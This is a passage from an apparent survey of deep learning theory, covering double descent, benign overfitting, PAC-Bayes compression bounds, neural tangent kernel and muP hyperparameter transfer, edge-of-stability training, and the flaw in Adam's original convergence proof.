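| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The minimum-norm solution also loses part of the true pattern. If 1,000 features matter equally, a fit to 100 examples recovers on average only a tenth of the pattern's squared size, so the large model predicts badly even though noise hardly affects it. Whether the second descent ends at a good model depends on the data.

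### The physicists' peak

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces this peak to 1989, about thirty years before Belkin and colleagues named it. That year, F. Vallet and two colleagues found it in experiments with minimum-norm least squares on artificial data. They varied the number of examples instead of the number of parameters, but the peak depends on the ratio of the two. In 1990 the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very many parameters, that the solution improves as soon as the ratio moves away from one. Anders Krogh and John Hertz analysed the effect of noise near the same point in the early 1990s. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves for real data that closely resemble those of 2018.

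Double descent therefore surprised people who had learned the U-shaped curve from statistics and capacity theory, not theorists in general. Decades earlier, physicists had calculated average behaviour on random data, and their results included both the peak and the recovery. But Loog and colleagues cite nobody who used those results to forecast that very large neural networks would do well, and apparently nobody did.

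Belkin and colleagues suggest that so few people noticed the peak because common research habits hide it. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularization, and neural network researchers ended training when test error stopped improving.

### When memorizing noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a linear model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal directions of the data, from largest to smallest. After setting aside the first k directions, there are two ways to measure how many remain:

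r_k = (sum of the remaining λ) / (largest remaining λ)

R_k = (sum of the remaining λ)² / (sum of their squares)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both give the number of remaining directions. If a few are much larger than the rest, both give less. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n, the number of examples. If k\* is small compared with n, memorizing noise of variance σ² adds about this much to the squared test error, up to a constant factor:

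σ² × (k\*/n + n/R_k\*)

For example, suppose there are 10,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Then k\* is 10 and R_k\* is a million, so the formula gives 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1 percent of the noise variance. The model stores the noise in a million weak directions that barely affect its predictions. With only 10,000 weak directions, the harm would be comparable to the noise variance. The model also loses too much of the true pattern unless r₀ is small compared with n, and here r₀ is only 20.

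Benign overfitting needs far more parameters than examples, which is the reverse of the textbook advice. When the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, the conditions are narrow. If the kth largest variance falls roughly as 1/k^α, overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and there is a suitable logarithmic factor. Overfitting is benign under a much wider range of conditions when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples.

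The theorem also assumes that the best prediction is a linear function of the inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the minimum-norm solution generally doesn't approach the best linear predictor as data accumulate. The linear theory shows that memorization can be harmless, but it doesn't predict which deep networks will memorize harmlessly.

### Wilson's defence

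Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He agrees that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain large networks. He defends classical theory with other old tools, which depend on how plausible each function is instead of how many functions a model can represent.

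Wilson's central idea is a soft inductive bias, which prefers some functions without ruling any out. One of his examples is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty of γʲ times the square of the coefficient of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on a constant term of the same size. The polynomial therefore uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. With such a penalty, Wilson's 150th-degree polynomial described simple data sensibly but could also fit pure noise, much as the networks in the random-label experiments did.

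The corresponding guarantee modifies the bound for N functions that led to the vacuous result of 1,490 percentage points. Before seeing any data, someone gives each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof gives each function h its own margin of error, set so that the chance of exceeding it is at most P(h)δ. These chances add up to at most δ across all functions. If all N functions have weight 1/N, this gives the old bound. But if a function that takes C bits to describe has a weight of about 2^−C, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C, and the bound no longer depends on the size of the class.

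With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a trained network that compresses to 1 kilobyte (8,000 bits) has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. At 10 kilobytes the bound is 74 points, and above about 18 kilobytes it is vacuous. A million 32-bit weights take up 4,000 kilobytes, so a network of that size must be extremely compressible for the bound to be informative.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, can save more bits. They apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q and replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far Q departs from the prior distribution P. If a weight works equally well anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3, its later digits don't add to the bound.

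### From MNIST to language models

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain the first widely noticed non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, they guaranteed an error of at most about 16 percent for a randomized network whose actual error was about 3 percent. For random labels their bound was vacuous, as it should be. Another group obtained a non-vacuous bound for ImageNet in 2018. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, guaranteed an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Under the simple formula above, even a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 500 bytes for the same guarantee.

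The researchers can compress the network this much because they let its weights vary only within a small subspace, so a short list of numbers describes them. The bound applies to this restricted network. Wilson replies that restricted networks often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that newer bounds for language models with billions of weights don't need this kind of compression.

Bounds for language models require other changes, because the loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text aren't independent. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound is informative if it guarantees a lower loss than that. Lotfi and colleagues began publishing informative bounds in 2023. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues, again including Wilson, published bounds that improve as language models grow.

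Researchers can calculate these numbers only after training the network, because they need its training loss and compressed size, so none of the numbers was a prediction. By then, they could also test the network directly. With 10,000 held-out images, the same kind of formula puts the true error at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, which is far tighter than any of the compression bounds. Engineers had also been building larger language models for years before Finzi's explanation of why they generalize better.

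An older, qualitative claim is a better candidate for a forecast. In 1995 the physicist David MacKay wrote that Bayesian researchers commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points, and Radford Neal studied networks with infinitely many hidden units. They relied on a prior distribution over the weights to prevent overfitting, so they saw no need to limit a model's size. They were right, well before deep learning took off. But their argument applied to Bayesian methods with carefully chosen priors, and they hadn't shown that ordinary gradient descent would behave similarly.

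### Why training finds good solutions

If a trained network has a short description, that explains why it generalizes, but not why training found such a network. One common answer, which *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys, is that gradient descent itself tends to find solutions that generalize well. Something like this is provable for least squares, where gradient descent from zero weights converges to the minimum-norm solution.

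Tom Goldstein's group defended a different answer in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights. They deliberately produced "poisoned" minima by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra examples. The resulting networks fitted the training set perfectly but did badly on new data. Such solutions therefore exist, though ordinary training doesn't find them. The group argued that they lie in narrower basins, and in many dimensions a small difference in width has an enormous effect on volume. If one basin is 1 percent wider than another in each of a million directions, its volume is about 10^4,321 times as large. (Some writers apply similar reasoning to whether training would produce an AI that hides its real goals.)

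The group also trained one image network with 13 different methods, two of which don't use gradients. All of the resulting networks generalized far better than a linear model. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues went further with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some happen to fit the training data. If each guess labelled each example by coin toss, fitting 20 two-class examples would take about a million draws, and fitting 50,000 would be infeasible. Chiang and colleagues therefore concentrated on very small training sets, where they found that methods without gradients reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

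Wilson uses this result to argue that good generalization doesn't require the optimizer's bias. He also thinks that good solutions fill a larger share of the space as networks grow. Later evidence is mixed on the first claim and counts against the second. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reports that Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that guess and check generalized worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks. The 2025 paper itself studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a linear network, and found that guess and check got worse as width increased and better as depth increased, while gradient descent did well throughout. If good solutions filled a larger share of the space in wider networks, guess and check should have improved with width.

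Architecture also affects whether a network favours simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) found that many untrained networks with random weights strongly favour them. This bias depends on components such as ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization, and other designs can favour functions of any complexity. Wilson also cites Goldblum's study as evidence that transformers favour simplicity, but GPT-2 acquired nearly all of that preference in training.

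### What the older tools leave open

Wilson concedes that it is still an open question why larger networks seem to compress better. Without an answer, nobody can use the bound to predict how a new architecture will perform before training it.

Wilson's bound also explains less about memorized noise than he suggests. If 20 percent of CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong at random, recording which ones are wrong and what they became takes about 1.36 bits per example, or 68,000 bits in all. A network that fits every label contains this information, so its description can't be much shorter. The bound then allows a gap of at least 68 percentage points, however well the network actually performs. Yet the linear theory proves that a model can sometimes memorize noise almost without harm. Wilson's own evidence on noisy labels shows only that a related Bayesian score and test performance both get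 worse as researchers alter more labels.

For double descent, Wilson points to PAC-Bayes bounds that follow the second descent, because larger networks with the same training error can be more compressible. Cheng and Spiegel maintain in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) that no existing framework has been shown to explain double descent in full generality. Their experiments do support Wilson and Pavel Izmailov's 2020 observation that averaging the predictions of many networks can remove the peak in test error.

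Cheng and Spiegel trained networks on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks trained with SGD had an average loss of 8.659, which corresponds to giving the correct label a typical probability of about 1 in 5,800. Cheng and Spiegel also ran a noisy version of training that approximately samples from all the networks that fit well. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave a loss of 2.303. Much of the peak in this experiment therefore came from relying on one overconfident network. Their theory gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't predict the height of the peak.

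## Infinite-width theory and hyperparameter transfer, 2018 to 2026

From 2018, other theorists tried to calculate the course of training in advance by letting the network's width go to infinity, whereas compression bounds apply only to networks that are already trained. In this limit, sums over many units become averages, which makes the equations of training much simpler. The resulting theory depends on how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. One choice gave an elegant theory that describes practical networks poorly, while another gave a rule for setting the learning rates of large language models.

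### The neural tangent kernel

In a network with one input, one hidden layer of n units and one output, the first choice of scaling is

f(x) = (1/√n) × (a₁φ(w₁x) + … + aₙφ(wₙx))

where φ is the nonlinear function and all the weights start as independent random numbers of size about 1. The random terms partly cancel, so their sum is about √n and the output is about 1.

In a network n units wide, changing a single weight changes the output by only about 1/√n times the change in the weight. But training moves all the weights in directions that reduce the error, so their effects add up. If each weight moves by 1/√n, the output changes by roughly n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 units, each weight has to move by only about 0.01 to change the output by about 1.

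Such small changes in the weights hardly affect what any hidden unit computes. Over this range, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, just as a small piece of a curve looks straight. The network therefore behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that for infinitely wide networks of any depth, a function called the neural tangent kernel does not depend on the random draw of the weights and stays constant throughout training. For two inputs, the kernel multiplies the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight at one input by the same slope at the other, then adds up the products. Its values for pairs of training examples form the matrix H in Simon Du's convergence proof. Each entry of H measures how a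 training step on one example affects the network's output on another.

The theory then predicts the whole course of training on squared error. The errors on the training examples split into components, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated the two largest eigenvalues as 0.0457 and 0.00108, so the first component shrinks at 42 times the rate of the second. Components with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier, which is a reason to stop training early. As in Du's proof, the training error goes to zero if no eigenvalue is zero. The theory also predicts test error. Averaged over random starting weights, the trained network's outputs on new inputs match those of kernel regression, a convex method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples.

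These results are exact only at infinite width. In a small test by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reported excellent agreement between the predictions of networks of practical size and those of their linear approximations.

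### Where trained networks did better

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) tested the theory on a harder problem by calculating the exact kernel for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the kernel was 10 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods of this type but 6 points less accurate than the corresponding finite network, so the theory underestimated how well such networks classify photographs.

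*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reports a best accuracy of about 78 percent for the plain kernel. A related kernel, for networks in which only the last layer learns, reached 89 percent with a new pooling operation and mirrored copies of the images, matching AlexNet, a trained network from 2012. This is a very good score for fixed features, but people had to design the changes that produced it.

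The most likely reason for the gap is that practical networks learn their features. Aitchison (2019) points out in *Why bigger is not always better* that the kernel of an infinite Bayesian network depends only on the network's hyperparameters, so the data can't change how the network represents inputs. Andrea Montanari told Communications of the ACM that it is easy to construct examples where neural networks work well and no kernel method does. In the same article, Mikhail Belkin, who was more hopeful about kernels, said such examples show what networks can compute, which may differ from what they compute in practice.

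A model doesn't have to be very wide to behave linearly during training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat and colleagues, 2018) showed that almost any model can be made to do so by scaling up its output. Suppose a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by 100. To change the scaled output by 1, training has to change the original output by only 0.01, and almost any smooth model is nearly linear over such a short range.

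### A limit in which features change

If the formula for a network's output divides by the width n instead of √n, changing a weight changes the output by about 1/n as much. To change the output by about 1, the n weights must each move by about 1, because n × 1/n × 1 = 1. This requires a learning rate that grows with n, and the hidden units change substantially however wide the network is.

Four groups worked out this limit in 2018, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*. They borrowed the mean-field approach from physics, following the distribution of weights across all the units rather than each unit separately. This distribution changes predictably during training. According to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, for a few years the theory covered only networks with one hidden layer, and it was unclear how to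 extend it.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu, then at Microsoft, extended the theory of feature learning in infinitely wide networks to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They considered all rules that scale the starting weights, the multipliers and the learning rates as powers of the width. They proved that if such a rule gives a stable and nontrivial limit, the network either learns features or behaves like a kernel method, but not both. The standard way of setting up networks leads to kernel behavior. Yang and Hu proposed a different rule, maximal update parametrization (muP), under which every layer learns as much as stability allows.

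### Deriving the rule in a small network

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the idea with a network that has one input, n hidden units without a nonlinear function, and one output:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x = (v·u)x

The input weights u start at a size of about 1, and the output weights v start at some size s. The slope for each input weight is proportional to its output weight, and vice versa. One training step therefore changes u to u + rθv and v to v + qθu, where r and q are the two layers' learning rates and θ is a number that depends on the example and the error. The output becomes

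(v·u + qθ(u·u) + rθ(v·v) + qrθ²(u·v))x

Here u·u is about n, and v·v is about ns².

In the standard setup, s is 1/√n and both layers have the same learning rate, r. Updating the output weights then changes the output in proportion to rn, and updating the input weights changes it in proportion to r. If engineers tune r at a width of 256 and use it at 4,096, the change due to the output weights is 16 times too large. Dividing r by 16 fixes this but makes the input weights learn 16 times too slowly.

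To avoid both problems, three quantities have to stay the same as n grows:

- qn, the change in the output due to the output weights
- rs, the change in each hidden unit
- rns², the change in the output due to the input weights

The first requires q to be proportional to 1/n. Dividing the third by the second gives ns, so s must be proportional to 1/n, and r must therefore be proportional to n. When the width rises from 256 to 4,096, the output weights should start 16 times smaller and have a learning rate 16 times lower, while the input weights' learning rate should be 16 times higher. The remaining terms shrink as the network gets wider.

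Language models usually train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent whose steps are about the same size whatever the slope. With Adam, muP keeps the input layer's learning rate constant and makes the rates for the hidden and output layers proportional to 1/n, where n is the network's width. The rates shrink with width because each hidden unit adds up n inputs, and if the changes to its weights align with those inputs, their combined effect grows in proportion to n. If the changes and inputs were unrelated, the effects would partly cancel and grow only as √n. The 1/n rule assumes that the changes stay aligned with the inputs throughout training.

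### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

If every layer changes by the same amount at every width, the best learning rate might also be the same at every width. Engineers could then find it on a small model and use it on a large one that would be too expensive to train dozens of times. Yang and colleagues found that between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed under muP.

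They then applied the method to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They tuned the settings on a model with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, using 7 percent of the compute needed to train the large model once. With those settings, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Overall, it performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

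The comparison had two flaws, which Yang and colleagues disclosed. The new run with the original settings mistakenly used a different type of attention. The muP model also diverged repeatedly, so they trained it at a higher numerical precision. Part of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to the learning rate.

A test on BERT, an earlier language model, gives better evidence that muP itself matters. With muP, settings copied from a 13-million-parameter model gave the 350-million-parameter version a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When Yang and colleagues copied settings between the same two sizes without muP, training diverged.

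### Other rules that transfer

Yang and colleagues also argued that muP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, muP is the only stable parametrization of this kind that satisfies a condition for feature learning at large widths. The theorem doesn't show that transfer requires this condition.

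In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of language models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared muP, the standard setup, and the setups from the tangent-kernel and mean-field theories, giving each layer its own learning rate. Hyperparameter transfer worked with all four. According to their fits for Adam, making the model 16 times wider changes the best base learning rate by at most about 15 percent for three of the setups. The best rate roughly doubles for the mean-field setup, which they attribute partly to rounding problems.

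The standard setup also gave better models, with a loss of 2.572 at the largest size compared with 2.599 for muP. A standard model with 15.3 billion parameters beat the muP model with 26.8 billion. Everett and colleagues argue that the 2022 comparison favoured muP because only the muP models had separate learning rates for each layer and constants tuned on a small model.

With Adam and weight decay, muP differs from a standard setup in four ways. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of these differences. Nearly all of muP's benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, the input layer that turns each token into a list of numbers. With that change alone, hyperparameters transferred about as well in the standard setup as in muP. Everett and colleagues had recommended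 almost the same recipe.

These results refute the claim that muP is unique and make much of its recipe look unnecessary. But they support the warning in *Tensor Programs V* about the standard setup, that lowering one shared learning rate for wider models would leave the word embeddings almost untrained.

### Weight decay and the failure of alignment

A more serious problem is the assumption that weight changes line up with a layer's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this alignment while training language models and found that it matched the assumption only briefly at the start. Their batches contained about a million tokens and their layers had at most a few thousand inputs, whereas the theory assumes a width much larger than the batch. An update made from so many tokens has little connection to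 any one of them.

Weight decay compensates for the failure. At each step it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from training, and the size of each update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). For a model 16 times wider, muP divides η by 16. The relative updates then end up four times smaller if λ stays the same, as muP prescribes, but the same size at both widths if engineers also multiply λ by 16.

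Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well when λ rose in this way and poorly when it stayed the same. So for most of training, transfer worked because weight decay cancelled muP's adjustment. The adjustment still helped early in training by acting as an extra warmup, a period of smaller steps. A stronger warmup could largely replace it, although muP remained slightly more stable at high learning rates.

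Weight decay can't fully explain the transfer, because Everett and colleagues got good transfer in their main experiments without it. Kosson and colleagues suggest that without decay, the weights keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate, so the relative updates again become similar across widths. Kosson and colleagues' measurements support the original aim of muP, which was to make a layer's outputs change at the same rate at every width, although muP's formula for achieving this was wrong for most of training.

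### Depth

The original theory covered only width. *Tensor Programs V* reported that most settings also transferred across depth in small tests, but it had no theory for this. Yang and other colleagues later argued that transfer across depth was not truly possible.

*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CompleteP, a method for transferring hyperparameters between transformers of different depths. In a transformer with L layers, CompleteP multiplies the output of each residual block by 1/L and adjusts the learning rates and weight decay to match. Yang and colleagues had preferred a factor of 1/√L, which for 100 layers is 0.1 rather than 0.01. With CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed about the same from 2 to 128 layers, while under muP and the 1/√L rule it shifted.

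The CompleteP paper justified the factor 1/L as the only choice in the range considered that keeps every layer learning nonlinearly as depth grows. CompleteP used 11.8 percent less computation than muP for a well-proportioned model with 1.9 billion parameters and 34.4 percent less for one with 179 layers. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) again found that hyperparameters tuned under plain muP transferred well across width but not to a much deeper model.

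### A proof after the fact

μP had been in use for years before *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges as width grows. The proof covers deep linear networks.

A single training step on one example shows why the best learning rate transfers across widths under muP. Suppose the right answer is y, the average squared input is k, and training changes L layers. A very wide network's output starts near zero, and after one step with learning rate η it is close to ηLky. This equals y when η = 1/(Lk), which doesn't depend on the width. At finite width n, the best rate differs from 1/(Lk) by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. Hayou proved that for any fixed number of steps, the best rate under muP also converges to a positive number as the width grows, whereas under the standard setup, which doesn't correct for width, it goes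 to zero.

The theorem supports the original reasoning but does not cover nonlinear units, Adam or weight decay. It also assumes a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity, while real runs have many more steps than units per layer.

### Use in industry, and what the rule predicts

Kosson and colleagues list Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A, both from 2025, among the language models trained with variants of muP. They think MetaP, an internal technique Meta used for Llama 4, is probably similar to muP. Configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it was trained with muP too. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the *Tensor Programs V* work, which had co-authors at OpenAI, but the citation doesn't prove that GPT-4 used muP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes muP as widely used in ordinary language models and says it has been tried in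 mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Hayou cites several studies of language and image-generating models that found mixed benefits.

Hyperparameter transfer with muP is one of the clearest cases of theory producing a useful forecast. Yang and Hu published the rule in 2020, and *Tensor Programs V* used it to choose the settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter model before training it. A wrong rule would have led to a poor loss or a failed run, as copying BERT's settings without muP did. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* calls muP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, and says that some people consider it the only one.

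The forecast that the best learning rate would stay stable as networks widened came from a heuristic argument backed by experiments, not from the theorems. Yang and Hu had designed muP to make very wide networks learn features. *Tensor Programs V* says it is unclear why transfer is useful at all. The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, yet if its predictions matched too, nobody would need the large model. The best learning rate must therefore stabilize at a much smaller width than the predictions do. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) studies when this happens, but it assumes that transfer holds under muP instead of proving it.

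The forecast is also limited to the settings for a larger version of a network that engineers have already designed. It doesn't predict what the larger version will be able to do. Yang and colleagues excluded dropout and weight decay from the settings that transfer because the right amount of regularization depends on the data as well as the model. Larger models usually train on more data too, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that muP doesn't directly cover that change.

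## Step sizes and scaling laws, where measurement came first

Engineers still find a good learning rate, or step size, by trial and error, though hyperparameter transfer can let them reuse a small network's rate on a large one. Classical optimization theory gives a limit on the learning rate based on how sharply the loss curves. When researchers measured this curvature in real networks during training, they found that training usually runs at this limit and slightly beyond it.

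### The largest safe step

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x and equals ½cx², a parabola with its lowest point at 0. The number c is the curvature, and the slope at x is cx. A gradient descent step of size s moves x to x − scx, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − sc. If s is greater than 2/c, this factor is below −1, and each step moves x past 0 to a point farther away on the other side. When c is 20, the limit on s is 0.1. With a step size of 0.09, the factor is −0.8, and 50 steps make the error 70,000 times smaller. With 0.11, it is −1.2, and 50 steps make the error 9,100 times larger.

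A loss with many weights curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest of these curvatures, called the sharpness, limits how large the step size can be. If the sharpness stays below 2/s, where s is the step size, a standard theorem guarantees that every step lowers the loss. From the 1990s, LeCun and others advised engineers to keep the step size below 2 divided by the sharpness, and ideally near 1 divided by the sharpness. Khodak (2025) explains in *Science of Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, that since gradient descent does work on deep networks, by this reasoning it should never reach a region where the sharpness exceeds 2/s.

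In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) checked this by measuring the sharpness throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/s. The weights then began to jump back and forth, as the parabola predicts, and the loss went up. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/s, while the loss fell unevenly over the rest of the run. The same thing happened in eleven networks trained on CIFAR-10 images and in a transformer trained on text. When the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again, from 200 towards 300.

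The classical calculation therefore predicts the wrong outcome, although its threshold is correct. The threshold remains correct even when the calculation is adjusted for momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of the previous step.

Following the rule would have required many more training steps. In one standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were tiny, so a step size that was always safe would have to be below 0.0009. Training would then take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the step size to 1/c at every step, but this did worse than a fixed step size based on the sharpness at the start.

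Convergence proofs that assume the sharpness stays below 2/s don't apply to training at these step sizes. In Allen-Zhu's proof for very wide networks, for instance, the loss falls at every step. The mismatch between such proofs and actual training shrinks as networks get wider, because the sharpness rises less in wider networks.

Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues partly anticipated this discovery in 2020. From experiments with SGD, they conjectured that the sharpness rises until it meets a stability limit, which for full-batch training is 2/s. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value determined by the step size alone.

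### Why training doesn't blow up

The parabola is misleading because its curvature never changes. Suppose instead that c is a second adjustable weight. The slope of ½cx² with respect to c is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the valley. Jumps from side to side cancel out in x, but every one of them lowers c. If the rest of the loss pushes c up by sa at each step, where a is a positive number, the two weights change as follows:

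x → (1 − sc)x

c → c + s(a − x²/2)

While x is small, c rises past 2/s, and the jumps in x start to grow. Once x² exceeds 2a, c falls. When c drops below 2/s, the jumps shrink and the cycle repeats.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived equations of this form for a general loss. They approximated the loss to third order because the usual second-order approximation treats the curvature as fixed. They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if it were kept out of regions sharper than 2/s. Their analysis assumes that training keeps pushing the sharpness up, which nobody has explained, and that the weights jump along only one direction.

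Real networks often jump in several directions at once, and the motion can be chaotic. So *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages over the jumps. In the example with two weights, c can hold steady at 2/s only if x² averages 2a. The same reasoning determines the average size of the jumps in a real network, and therefore their average effect on the other weights. The result is a smooth path called the central flow.

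The researchers calculated this path for six kinds of network, including a transformer and an LSTM, and ran real training from the same starting weights. The real weights generally stayed close to the path, and the theory also matched the smoothed loss curve and the size of the jumps. The evidence is a large collection of graphs, not a single measure of error. The match gets worse with larger step sizes, sudden spikes and ReLU units, and it is usually better for squared error than for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use.

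This is an unusually detailed prediction of how a network will train, but it is more useful as an explanation than as a practical forecast. The derivation is informal, relies on experiments to establish that the sharpness stops at 2/s, and covers only full-batch training without momentum. Calculating the flow also takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks. But the flow helped them explain RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They found that it tends to move towards flatter regions, where larger steps are possible, and that the loss fell more slowly when they removed this effect from the equations.

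### A wrong proof for a good optimizer

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, is RMSProp with momentum. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of recent slopes and a running average v of their squares, and it moves the weight by s × m/√v. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how much m and v depend on older slopes. Kingma and Ba included a proof that, on convex problems, Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights.

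Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, first presented in 2018, that the proof of Adam's convergence was wrong. It assumed that the multiplier s/√v never increases, but in Adam it can, because the effect of a large slope on v fades over later steps.

Their counterexample has one weight x between −1 and 1, and a loss whose slope repeats the pattern C, −1, −1, with C above 2. If C is 3, the slopes in each cycle add up to 1, so the best choice is x = −1. Suppose β₁ is 0 and β₂ is 0.1. Once v settles into its cycle, Adam moves x down by 1.05s on the steep step, then up by 0.76s and 0.97s on the other two. Dividing by √v shrinks the only step in the right direction to about the size of the others, so x rises over each cycle and ends at +1, the worst possible point.

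A β₂ of 0.1 is far below the usual 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues proved that for every pair of settings with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some convex problem. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended this result to all settings, using problems with slopes no larger than 3, and to newer optimizers such as AdamW and Muon.

Reddi and colleagues also proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far and has a valid convergence proof. Engineers mostly kept using Adam. The developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 trained them with Adam or AdamW at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which is within the range the 2018 theorem covers. The conference that gave Reddi and colleagues a best paper award in 2018 gave Adam's inventors a Test of Time award in 2025.

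The theorem is compatible with practice because it concerns problems chosen to make Adam fail after β₁ and β₂ are fixed, whereas engineers can adjust both settings to suit the problem they have. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, proved that for a given problem, Adam reaches or gets near a point of zero slope if β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ is below √β₂. They tried 2,500 combinations of the two settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training error was low for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times higher in a region where both were small. The required β₂ rises as batches get smaller, so engineers can try increasing it when Adam performs badly.

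Adam worked in practice, so someone who trusted the flawed original proof would have chosen better than someone who abandoned the method because of the correct theorem.

### How fast error falls with more data

Theory had also predicted how quickly test error falls with more data. Many results imply a power law, with error proportional to m^−a for m examples and an exponent a of ½ or 1. The bounds from capacity theory give ½, the same exponent as in opinion polls, where quadrupling the sample halves the sampling error. An exponent of 1 is possible under more favourable assumptions, such as that some function in the class is exactly right.

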